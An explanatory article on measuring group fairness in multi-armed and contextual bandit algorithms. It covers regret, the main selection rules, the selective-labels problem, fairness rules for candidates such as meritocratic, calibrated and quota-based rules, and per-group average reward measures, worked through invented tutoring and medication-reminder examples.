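# Measuring group fairness in algorithms that learn from their own choices

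## How a bandit algorithm learns, and why fairness measures for fixed datasets fall short

A bandit algorithm repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, records the result of each choice, and uses those results to make better choices. A news site can pick headlines for its visitors this way, and a clinic could pick treatments for its patients. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts can find the best one only by playing the others too. William R. Thompson wrote about the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. His aim, according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), was to treat patients as well as possible while learning which treatment worked best. The method has since spread across the web, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) lists Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn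 and Netflix among the companies that have used one version of it.

When a bandit algorithm serves people from different groups, the choices that turn out badly may fall mostly on one group, while the benefits of what the algorithm learns may go mostly to another. This is hard to measure because researchers developed the best-known fairness measures for a finished model and a fixed set of records, whereas a bandit algorithm keeps changing and produces its own records.

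### Rounds, arms and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) starts from a simple protocol with K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), which the algorithm does not know. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, such as no click or a click, the mean is the probability that the reward is 1.

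The algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it picked, which is called bandit feedback. For example, a doctor who prescribes one drug never finds out how the same patient would have done on another. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did, which Slivkins classes as full feedback.

Often the algorithm also knows something about the person before it chooses, such as their age, location or past behaviour. This information is called the context, and the problem is then called a contextual bandit. The best arm may differ from person to person, so the algorithm has to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps contexts to arms.

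A bandit algorithm has to explore, because it sees results only for the arms it picks. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest estimate so far, on three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It did not always find the best arm. Suppose it tries the worst arm first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that arm is now above 0.5, its starting estimate for the untried arms, so it picks the same arm again. The estimate then drifts down towards 0.7 but stays above 0.5, so the algorithm never tries the other two.

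The usual yardstick for a bandit algorithm is total regret, the reward it lost by not choosing the best arm every time. After t rounds in which it chose arms a₁ to aₜ,

R(t) = t × μ(best) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ)].

If one drug cures 60% of patients and another 40%, giving the worse drug to 30 out of 100 patients results in a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6 cures. In a contextual bandit, regret is measured against the best arm for each person who arrives. A good algorithm still accumulates regret, but more and more slowly, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

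Regret is a total over everyone, so those six lost cures count the same whether the 30 patients came from all over the city or from a single neighbourhood. Splitting the total by group gives group regret, which is one way to measure which groups bore the losses.

### Three rules for choosing

Upper-confidence-bound rules, UCB for short, score each arm by how good it could plausibly be. The version Slivkins presents, UCB1, tries every arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

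average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen that arm. A high score can come from good results or from a lack of data, and either is a reason to try the arm.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, arms 1 and 2 have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 has had five tries and two successes. For a run of 10,000 rounds, UCB1 gives arm 1 a score of about 0.74 and arm 2 about 0.54. Arm 3 scores 2.3, which is impossible for a success rate and reflects how little five tries can establish. The next person therefore gets arm 3. If its success rate stays at 0.4, each person after that gets it too, until it has had roughly 160 tries, even though arm 1 looks better the whole time.

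LinUCB carries the idea over to contexts. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, assume that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features x, with unknown weights θ for each arm. The algorithm estimates the weights by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and picks the arm with the highest

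xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀM⁻¹x).

The first term is the predicted reward. In the second, M is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all earlier rounds in which the algorithm chose that arm, and α sets how strongly uncertainty counts. Suppose the only features are two indicators for which of two groups the person belongs to. The second term then reduces to α/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times members of that person's group have received that arm. Data about a small group come in slowly, so this term shrinks slowly for its members. On more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that doesn't use context.

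Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. For rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm keeps two counts per arm, both starting at 1. It adds one to the first count after a success and one to the second after a failure. The counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is for that arm. In each round the algorithm draws one success rate at random from each arm's curve, picks the arm with the highest draw, and updates only that arm's counts. In the situation above, Russo and colleagues report that it would choose arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 3 with probability 0.18 and arm 2 practically never. UCB1 would certainly give the next person arm 3. Both rules explore the same uncertainty, but they spread the risk quite differently across the people who come next.

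### Two fairness measures for fixed datasets

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss two measures that turn up throughout the literature. Both concern a yes-or-no decision Ŷ, a group G and a true outcome Y. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1).

Equalized odds requires equal rates among people whose true outcome is the same:

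P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For a bank, the y = 1 case means that applicants who would repay are equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to (equal true positive rates). The y = 0 case means the same for applicants who would default (equal false positive rates).

Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for two reasons. A bank can satisfy it by lending to creditworthy people in one group and carelessly chosen people in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between the groups. Equalized odds avoids both problems, but checking it requires knowing the true outcome of every person in the data. Hardt and colleagues assume that these outcomes are known and that there are enough samples to ignore sampling error.

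### What changes when the algorithm collects its own data

A bandit algorithm never has a record of every action's outcome, because it observes only the outcomes of the actions it took. For example, a bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, the bank lends to 50 in each group, and 45 of each 50 repay. The bank's records for the two groups look identical. But if 5 of the refused applicants in one group would have repaid, and 30 in the other, the true positive rates are 45 out of 50 and 45 out of 75, or 90% and 60%. The bank cannot see this difference in its records. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more generally that, without further assumptions, data of this kind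 do not determine measures that condition on the true outcome. Leaving out people whose outcomes are missing does not solve the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be too high where it matters most, for instance if the defendants whom judges denied bail would not have reoffended.

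Demographic parity avoids this problem because it uses only decisions, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that one can still estimate it directly. But it requires a "positive" decision, such as approving a loan, and a choice between two drugs doesn't have one. Giving drug 1 to the same share of both groups would be a strange goal if the drug worked in only one of them.

Past choices also shape the data. In the setting Hardt and colleagues describe, the records exist before the predictor does and don't depend on it. Russo and colleagues point out that online systems often generate their own training data. A greedy algorithm that gets stuck can produce thousands of records about one arm and none that could correct its mistake. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, apply this to groups. A bank may have little data about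 people whom lenders used to exclude, so its predictions about them are less certain. If it refuses them because of that uncertainty, it gathers no new data about them and stays uncertain. One remedy they describe, taken directly from UCB, is to approve a loan when the predicted chance of repayment plus its margin of error exceeds the threshold.

The gap between groups also changes as the policy changes. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports experiments on recorded data in which a program learned a better policy with no fairness constraint. In an income dataset split by gender, a policy that chose at random gave the two groups average rewards of 0.498 and 0.501. After optimisation the averages were 0.902 and 0.737, so the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.165. Both groups received much higher rewards than before, so the wider gap is not necessarily a harm. But an audit of the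 random policy would have found nearly equal rewards and missed the gap that developed later. A bandit algorithm revises its policy as it learns, so a single audit goes out of date quickly.

A bandit algorithm learns while it is in use, so its early mistakes affect the people it serves. An ordinary classifier's mistakes in training harm no one, because an engineer can fix the model before anyone uses it. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) observes that standard algorithms treat the losses from early exploration as acceptable when spread over a long run, and that in a clinical trial the first patients bear those losses. A policy that ends up treating both groups equally well may have harmed one of them while it was learning, and a check of the final policy would not reveal that harm.

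Lee and colleagues note that exploration could also breach non-discrimination law, even if the eventual policy is better for the group, because it may mean refusing a loan to someone the model expects to repay or giving different answers to two people with the same features. The learning phase can be long. They cite an experiment by Kilbertus and colleagues in which exploring policies overtook a deterministic one only at time step 50, which may be too late where there are few decisions to make.

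### Recipients and candidates

Fairness research on bandits uses the word "group" both for people who receive the chosen action and its reward (a recipient group) and for people who are the options the algorithm chooses among (a candidate group).

*Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2020) illustrates fairness to recipients with two students, Alice and Bob, who are in the same grade and have the same marks. A system recommends a teaching video to each, and the reward is how much the student's performance improves afterwards, which is 0.60 for Alice and 0.80 for Bob. Even if the system showed videos with female speakers as often as videos with male speakers, Alice would still have learned less. Huang and colleagues therefore compare each group's cumulative mean reward, which is the average reward its students have received so far.

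Hiring is the standard example on the candidate side. Each applicant is an arm, and the employer picks one. The employer receives the reward, which is the quality of the work, while the applicant gains by being selected or loses by being passed over. Total regret is a poor measure of fairness to applicants. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that a policy can keep total regret small while repeatedly disadvantaging the same arms. For example, an employer who always picks the same one of two equally good applicants has no regret.

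### A running example

An invented case with recipient groups is small enough to work through by hand. A health app reminds people to take their medicine. Each time a person arrives, the app sends one of two messages, and the reward is 1 if the person takes the medicine and 0 if not. Of all arrivals, 80% belong to group A and 20% to group B. The success rates are these:

| | Group A (80% of arrivals) | Group B (20% of arrivals) |
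|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Message 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Message 1 works better for group A and message 2 for group B. The response rates stay fixed over time, and the app starts with no data on them. After each reminder, it records whether the person responded to the message they received, but it can't observe how they would have responded to the other one. Its designers also have to decide whether it may use a person's group to choose a message (a group-aware policy) or not (a group-blind policy).

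## Fairness towards the people being chosen

In cases such as hiring, where the candidates are the arms, researchers have proposed several rules for how often the algorithm may or must select each candidate. The rules differ in how much they make selection depend on merit, and they differ widely in how much the employer loses by following them.

A small invented example is enough to compare them. A tutoring agency hires one of three freelance tutors for each lesson. The reward is 1 if the pupil passes a short test afterwards and 0 if not. Ana and Ben belong to candidate group X, and Cleo belongs to candidate group Y. The pupils are the recipients, half of them from North School and half from South School. The pass rates, which the agency doesn't know at first, are these:

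| | North pupils | South pupils | All pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (group X) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ben (group X) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cleo (group Y) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose for now that the agency ignores the pupils' schools. Ana is then the best tutor, and Ben and Cleo are equally good. An agency that knew this and cared only about passes would always hire Ana.

### Never favouring a worse candidate

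Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, start from the idea that an employer should never favour a worse candidate over a better one, even while it is unsure which is which. Let pₜ(i) be the probability that the algorithm selects candidate i in round t, given everything it has seen so far. The algorithm satisfies meritocratic fairness if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of candidates:

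pₜ(i) > pₜ(j) only if μ(i) > μ(j).

Always hiring Ana satisfies this definition, and so does drawing lots among all three tutors before every lesson. Giving Ben a better chance than Cleo violates it, because they are equally good. The definition does not refer to groups, so the employer may hire fewer people from a group with fewer strong candidates. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the definition to rounds with several hires, and its algorithms don't need group membership as an input.

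The requirement reduces reward only while the algorithm is learning who is best, because the policy with the highest reward already satisfies it. UCB1 often chooses a candidate simply because it has little data on them, and that candidate may well be worse than the one it passes over. A fair algorithm can't explore this way, because it has to give two candidates the same chance until it has enough evidence that one is better.

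The algorithm that Joseph and colleagues propose, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each candidate, a range that very probably contains the candidate's true mean. Suppose that after some lessons the intervals are 0.72 to 0.88 for Ana, 0.55 to 0.75 for Ben and 0.45 to 0.65 for Cleo. Ana's interval overlaps with Ben's, so those two may be equally good and need the same chance of being hired. The same is true of Ben and Cleo. The agency must therefore hire each of the three with probability one third, even though Ana's interval lies entirely above Cleo's and the agency can be confident that Ana is better than Cleo. Ana and Cleo are "chained" through Ben. In each round, FairBandits draws lots among everyone chained to the candidate with the highest upper limit, and it drops the rest for good.

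The chain can get long when there are many candidates. To show that no fair algorithm can avoid this, Joseph and colleagues construct an example with k candidates whose possible means rise from about 1/3 to about 2/3 in steps of 1/(3k). A coin toss sets each candidate's mean to one of two adjacent values, so any two neighbouring candidates are equally good with probability 1/4.

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so telling two adjacent rungs apart takes on the order of k² observations of a candidate. Until then, neighbours may be equal, so the algorithm has to select all k candidates equally often. Each candidate is selected about once in k rounds, so collecting k² observations of each takes on the order of k³ rounds (more exactly, k³ ln(1/δ)). During this phase the average reward is at most 1/2 + 1/k, while the best candidate's mean is at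 least 2/3, so the regret per round doesn't shrink. Going from 10 candidates to 20 makes the phase about eight times as long. UCB1's regret guarantee becomes useful after a number of rounds proportional only to k.

FairBandits matches this limit, with total regret at most of order √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)). But the ladder is a worst case. Ana is 0.2 ahead of the other tutors, so her interval would stop overlapping theirs fairly soon.

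How quickly a fair algorithm can learn depends on how the candidates' features determine rewards. If rewards are linear in the features, it can learn in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the number of features. Joseph and colleagues show that the number of rounds can grow exponentially if a candidate succeeds only by having every item on an unknown list of yes-or-no features.

The newest result shows that fairness adds little regret in a more orderly setting. Joseph and colleagues let each candidate's features change arbitrarily from round to round. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* keeps the candidates fixed and draws one shared context at random in each round, such as the viewer for whom a video platform picks a creator. With linear rewards, requiring fairness then raises the best achievable regret on the hardest problems from order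 log T to order log² T, an extra factor of about 14 at a million rounds, ignoring constants. As with the cubic delay, this happens because the algorithm has to keep randomising while the order of two candidates is unclear. The guarantee covers every possible context in every round, including rare ones where an average over contexts could hide unfair treatment.

### Chances in proportion to merit

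Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, consider meritocratic fairness too weak because it lets an employer always hire a candidate who is only slightly better than the others, or draw lots when one candidate is far better. Under their alternative, calibrated fairness, each candidate's chance of being hired equals the probability that they would turn out best in that round, with ties split evenly.

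This can differ a lot from ranking candidates by their means. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one candidate always produces a reward of 1, and another produces 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The first has the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.8, but the second does better in 40% of rounds and so should get 40% of the work. Ties are common for the tutors, because more than one could succeed with the same pupil. Splitting the ties evenly gives Ana about 43% of the lessons and Ben and Cleo about 29% each. The pass rate is then 0.69, compared with 0.80 if Ana taught everyone.

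An algorithm can't hit these shares exactly while it is still learning, so Liu and colleagues define a fairness regret. In each round, it adds up the amounts by which candidates' chances of selection fall below their calibrated shares. Their algorithm selects everyone equally often at first and then uses a variant of Thompson sampling. The variant draws a success rate for each candidate, as usual, then draws a success or failure at that rate and picks among the candidates with the best result. Ordinary Thompson sampling compares only the rates, so it gradually stops selecting weaker candidates. With the additional draw, they always have a chance of being selected.

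Up to logarithmic factors, the fairness regret is at most of order (kT)^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Ordinary regret per round does not, because the agency keeps losing about 11 passes in every 100 lessons once it reaches the calibrated shares.

### Guaranteed shares

Other rules guarantee a share of the selections whatever the candidate's merit. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, assign each candidate i a minimum rate rᵢ. If Nᵢ(t) is the number of times the algorithm has selected candidate i in the first t rounds, then after every round

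⌊rᵢ × t⌋ − Nᵢ(t) ≤ α,

where α is the shortfall the employer tolerates and the brackets mean rounding down. Each rate must be below 1/k, because they regard a guarantee of more than an equal share as unfair in itself. One of their examples is a system that earns more by showing an advert to men. A minimum rate would guarantee women a share of the displays.

The method works with any bandit algorithm. It chooses a candidate who has fallen too far behind their minimum, and otherwise lets the underlying algorithm choose. With a 20% minimum for each tutor, Ana ends up with 60% of the lessons and the pass rate is 0.72. Compared with always hiring Ana, the agency loses 8 passes per 100 lessons forever, so ordinary regret grows in proportion to T.

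Patil and colleagues therefore measure regret against the best policy that respects the minimum rates. By that standard, the total regret of their version of UCB1 eventually stops growing, because the guaranteed lessons provide enough data on the weaker tutors that the algorithm no longer needs to explore further. The two results don't conflict, because a quota may greatly reduce the total reward even when learning under it adds little regret.

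*Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Cuellar and colleagues, 2020) uses contexts to reduce the loss caused by guaranteeing each candidate a minimum chance of selection. It requires only that each candidate's chance, averaged over all contexts, reaches the minimum in every round. The agency can then give all of Cleo's lessons to South pupils, whose pass rate with her is only 0.1 lower than with Ana. The overall pass rate rises from 0.72 to 0.74, and each tutor works as much as before.

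If every candidate were the best choice in some sufficiently common context, guaranteeing each a minimum selection rate would not reduce performance. Chen and colleagues simulated cases in which one candidate was best only in a context that made up 10% of rounds, and performance began to fall once the minimum rate exceeded 10%. With M contexts, K candidates and T rounds, their algorithm's regret against the best fixed policy that meets the minimum is of order √(TMK ln K), essentially the same as without the constraint. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each candidate a minimum total reward instead of a minimum number of selections.

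*Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020) sets each group's share of selections. Equal group probability gives every group the same chance of selection, whatever its size. Proportional parity makes a group's chance proportional to its number of candidates. Group X has two tutors, Ana and Ben, and group Y has one, Cleo, so Cleo gets half of the lessons under equal group probability and a third under proportional parity. If the agency always hires the best tutor within each group, Ana gets all the remaining lessons and Ben gets none.

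Ben is as good as Cleo, so this division breaks meritocratic fairness, and no other division with equal group probability would satisfy it. If Cleo gets half of the lessons, Ben must get half as well, which leaves none for Ana, the best of the three. Proportional parity can be reconciled with meritocratic fairness by drawing lots among all three tutors, but this lowers the pass rate to 0.67.

The obvious way to enforce equal group probability is to toss a coin to choose the group and then run an ordinary bandit algorithm within it. Schumann and colleagues point out that regret then grows linearly, because about half the lessons go to Cleo and the agency loses an average of 0.2 passes on each. They avoid this linear growth by assuming that the recorded rewards are biased against one group and measuring regret on corrected rewards, which then grows in proportion to T^(2/3). In their simulations,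 an algorithm built on this assumption selected candidates from the disadvantaged group roughly in proportion to the group's size, for instance about 20% of the time when it had 2 of the 10 candidates.

### Ranking candidates within their own group

Sometimes it makes little sense to compare candidates from different groups directly. A university hiring researchers from several disciplines can't simply compare their citation counts, because citation habits differ between fields. Similarly, members of one group may have acquired fewer skills because they had less financial support. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) gives both examples and instead compares each candidate with members of their own group. A candidate's relative rank is the share of their group whose expected reward is no higher than theirs, and a policy is group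 meritocratic fair if it always selects the candidate with the highest relative rank.

Suppose the tutoring agency now sees one new applicant from each group every day. Pass rates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 among tutors in group X, and between 0.4 and 0.7 in group Y. Today's applicant from X has a pass rate of 0.7, and the applicant from Y has a pass rate of 0.6. The tutor from X is better than half of their group, which gives them a rank of 0.5, while the tutor from Y is better than two thirds of theirs. The rule selects the tutor from Y, although the tutor from X would help more pupils pass.

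Over many days, an agency that always hired the better tutor would choose a tutor from group Y only one time in six and reach an average pass rate of 0.71. Under the within-group rule, each group gets half of the jobs and the average is 0.68. Tossing a coin also splits the jobs evenly, but the average drops to 0.63. Ranking within groups avoids much of the loss from tossing a coin because it still picks people who are strong for their group.

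An equal split follows from the definition, though it isn't stated there, because relative ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, provided that rewards vary continuously and the groups' candidates arrive independently of each other. The split also helps the algorithm learn, since every group keeps supplying data without deliberate exploration. Grazzi and colleagues use the first half of the past rounds to estimate how features predict rewards and the second half to estimate each group's distribution of rewards, then select the candidate with the highest estimated rank. For K candidates with d features each, the total loss in relative rank is of order K³ + √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

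When the groups' reward distributions differ, the best policy by ordinary regret may have linear regret by this rank-based measure, and vice versa. In a simulation with US census data, which used an estimate of income in place of job performance, the fair algorithm selected about the same percentage of applicants from each of six ethnic groups. Two ordinary algorithms selected smaller percentages from four of the groups. The fair algorithm lost more reward than the ordinary algorithms but less than random selection.

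Whether this trade is reasonable depends on why the groups' rewards differ. For citation counts, relative rank corrects a misleading measure. But when the tutors' average pass rate is lower, fewer pupils pass, regardless of why the groups differ.

### Similar people, similar chances

Meritocratic fairness lets an employer reject someone every time because another candidate is very slightly better. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, prevent this by limiting how quickly the chance of selection may change from one person to the next. They build on a principle that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, that similar people should receive similar treatment. In the hiring version of their model, applicants come one at a time. The two arms are hiring and rejecting, and the applicant's features are the context. If p(x) is the probability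 of hiring someone with features x, Lipschitz fairness requires

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for all possible applicants x and x′. A smaller L makes the rule stricter.

For example, an agency might choose applicants by a single feature, a test score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gain the score minus 0.5 by hiring someone rather than rejecting them. Without a fairness rule, it hires an applicant with 0.51 and rejects one with 0.49. With L = 5, their chances of being hired may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The best fair policy raises the chance steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6, so the two applicants have chances of 55% and 45%. One may still be hired and the other rejected, because the rule limits only the difference in their chances.

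The agency loses little under this rule, because the policy randomises only where hiring and rejecting are almost equally good. In the example, the loss is 1/(24L²) per applicant, or about 0.0017 at L = 5, which is 1.3% of what the agency could gain without the rule. Xue and colleagues prove more generally that the loss is of order 1/L² once L is large enough.

Learning the best fair policy is harder. Without the fairness constraint, and with rewards linear in the features, an employer only needs to know which side of a straight boundary an applicant falls on. It can find that boundary by estimating a fixed number of weights, so the problem is parametric and regret grows as √T. With the constraint, the employer must also decide how the chance of hiring should vary along the boundary. Raising the chance at one point also raises it for everyone nearby, on both sides. This increases the employer's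 reward where many good applicants are just above the boundary and few weak ones are just below it, and reduces it where the numbers are reversed.

So the best fair policy depends on how applicants are distributed around the whole boundary, and an employer who knew every weight exactly would still have to learn this. The unknown is now an entire function, which makes the problem nonparametric. With d features, the regret against the best fair policy is of order

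√T for d ≤ 3, and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for d ≥ 4,

up to logarithmic factors. That means T^(2/3) for four features and T^(3/4) for five. At a million rounds, √T is 1,000 while T^(3/4) is about 32,000. When distance means the sum of the differences in each feature, Xue and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can achieve a better rate. Their proof keeps the rewards fixed and changes only how many applicants there are at different places near the boundary.

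These rates are for the hardest populations, and regret can grow more slowly in others. In simulations with four features and a symmetric population, regret grew roughly as √T, because the best chance of selection was one half everywhere on the boundary. In a population where that chance varied, regret grew as about T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3). Xue and colleagues also tested the method on census records, where the algorithm predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised its accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% after 32,768 rounds.

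Someone also has to decide which applicants count as similar. Joseph and colleagues see this as a weakness, because much of the difficulty of defining fairness lies in choosing the distance measure. Meritocratic fairness compares applicants by their expected reward instead, but the algorithm has to learn those rewards as it makes its choices.

### Fair shares for tutors, unequal results for pupils

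All of these rules protect candidates, but the example of the original three tutors shows that they guarantee little for the pupils. The table gives the long-run pass rates at each school if the agency ignores pupils' schools when hiring. Under the two group rules, the agency hires the best tutor within each group.

| Hiring rule | Ana / Ben / Cleo | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best tutor (meritocratic) | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
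| Calibrated shares | 43% / 29% / 29% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| At least 20% each | 60% / 20% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Equal group probability | 50% / 0% / 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Proportional parity | 67% / 0% / 33% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

North pupils do better in every row of the table. Always hiring Ana satisfies meritocratic fairness, even within each school, but leaves the widest gap between the schools. It would also satisfy Lipschitz fairness at its strictest, L = 0, if the pupils were the people whose treatment had to be similar, because every pupil gets the same tutor. The gap arises because Ana is more successful at North.

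If the agency does use the schools, the gap between them can vary even when the tutors' shares and the overall pass rate stay the same. Under the 20% minimum, the most efficient plan sends Cleo only to South pupils. Ben can go to either school, because he is 0.2 behind Ana at both. If he teaches only North pupils, the pass rates are 0.82 at North and 0.66 at South. If he teaches only South pupils, they are 0.90 and 0.58. Both plans have an overall pass rate of 0.74 and give every tutor the same amount of work, so an audit of hiring shares would find no difference between them. But the gap is 0.16 in the first plan and 0.32 in the second.

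Equal results for the pupils don't guarantee fair treatment of the tutors either. Suppose the agency hires Ben for every North pupil and Ana for every South pupil. Both schools then have a pass rate of 0.7, and the reward gap is zero. But Cleo never works, which violates both group rules and any minimum rate for her. Ben gets all the North lessons although Ana is better with those pupils, so the plan isn't meritocratic. Compared with having Ana teach everyone, South does no better and North does worse. Reaching equality this way is known as levelling down.

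## Cumulative mean reward per group: definition and hard cases

The hiring rules leave open how well the pupils do. To measure fairness to recipients, Huang and colleagues keep a running average of the rewards each group receives. For group g, this cumulative mean reward is

r̄(g) = (sum of rewards in the rounds that served group g) / (number of those rounds).

For example, the health app might have sent ten reminders. Eight went to members of group A, five of whom took their medicine, and two went to members of group B, one of whom did. The average reward is 5/8 = 0.625 for group A and 1/2 = 0.5 for group B, so the reward gap is 0.125.

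An algorithm is fair under this definition if the two expected averages are equal, E[r̄(A)] = E[r̄(B)]. It is unfair if they differ by more than a tolerance τ, which the user of the measure must choose.

### Expected gaps and actual gaps

The expectation averages over all the randomness, including who arrives, how they respond and which arms the algorithm picks. In a single run, even a fair rule can produce an unequal record. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a platform that shows adverts from two companies with equal bids. Suppose the platform tosses a fair coin to choose each advert, and each company's share should stay between 40% and 60%. The chance that the shares are in that range is about 74% after 20 adverts and 96% after 100.

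Two groups can also have equal expected averages even though every run has a lasting gap between them. Suppose a second app has two message styles. Style 1 works for 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and style 2 works for 50% of group A and 70% of group B. On the first day, the app tosses a coin to pick a style and then uses it forever. Each group's expected average is 0.6, so the app counts as fair, but every run has a gap of about 0.2.

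Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, instead take the expectation given what has already happened. Once the coin has landed, the expected gap is 0.2, which reveals the problem. They also distinguish between the average outcome so far, the average probability of success so far, and the probability of success in the current round. For the app, these are the share of reminders that worked, the average success rate of the messages it has sent, and the success rate of the message it sends now.

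### From videos to students

Huang and colleagues introduced the measure because earlier work on fair recommendation protected the items, such as small companies' products, but not the customers who received them. In their example, Alice and Bob differ only in gender, and the system could satisfy a rule about videos while Alice learned less than Bob.

The stated aim is that male and female students with similar profiles should benefit equally. But the formula compares the average for all male students with the average for all female students, whatever their profiles. If the male students were mostly in a higher grade, and students in that grade gained more from any video, the averages would differ even if the two students in every matched pair, like Alice and Bob, did equally well. The averages can also be equal when students in matched pairs benefit unequally.

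### What the average assumes

Using average reward to measure fairness assumes that reward measures the benefit to the person served, and that 0.6 means the same benefit for everyone. This is more plausible for doses of medicine than for star ratings, because one group may rate more generously. Grazzi and colleagues rank candidates within their own group for a similar reason, but ranking rewards this way would not help here, because the average relative rank within any group is about one half whatever its members received, so every gap would disappear.

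The same recorded outcome may matter more to some people than to others. A missed dose, for example, is usually more dangerous when the drug is a blood thinner than when it is a vitamin. A plain average gives everyone's reward the same weight, however much the outcome affects them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies social choice theory to AI systems, suggests that a fair balance over many decisions would ideally give priority to the people an outcome affects most.

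The cumulative mean also gives each round the same weight, so frequent users count more than occasional ones. If one member of group B gets 90 reminders and responds to 90% of them, while another gets 10 and responds to 10%, their average reward is 0.82 over rounds but 0.5 over people.

Finally, the measure works only if a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail, using a plan to deliver 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under one schedule, the first country gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and the second country gets the same in the last two. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. The totals are equal, but under the first schedule the second country waits two months while the disease may be spreading.

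### Other ways to add up rewards

Several other measures use the same rewards but weight them differently. Two histories of 10,000 arrivals, 80% from group A and 20% from group B, show how much the weighting matters.

In the first history, the two-style app uses style 1 for the first 5,000 arrivals and style 2 for the rest, so group A's success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and group B's rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In the second history, the original health app sends everyone message 1 for the first 9,000 arrivals, with success rates of 0.7 for group A and 0.4 for group B. It then sends group B message 2, which raises that group's rate to 0.6. The table gives the expected gap, group A minus group B.

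| Measure | Taking turns | Late repair |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3,600 | 4,760 |
| Cumulative mean reward | 0 | 0.28 |
| Average over the last 1,000 arrivals | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Discounted average, recent rounds count most | −0.20 | 0.17 |
| Discounted average, early rounds count most | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Value of the final policy | −0.20 | 0.10 |

The total mostly reflects that group A is four times as large. Totals are more useful when an algorithm decides whether to serve people at all, or when bad service drives them away. If the members of group B whom the reminders helped least stopped using the app, the group's average would rise while its total fell. Alamdari and colleagues simulate lending and compare the total number of loans each group has received.

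An average over a recent window responds faster to changes. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines short-term fairness similarly, as equal outcomes or performance among the people who take part in a given period. But the result depends on the window's length. When the app takes turns, a window covering the last 5,000 arrivals shows a gap of 0.2 in favour of group B, while one covering all 10,000 shows none. A short window also holds few members of a small group, which makes that group's average noisy.

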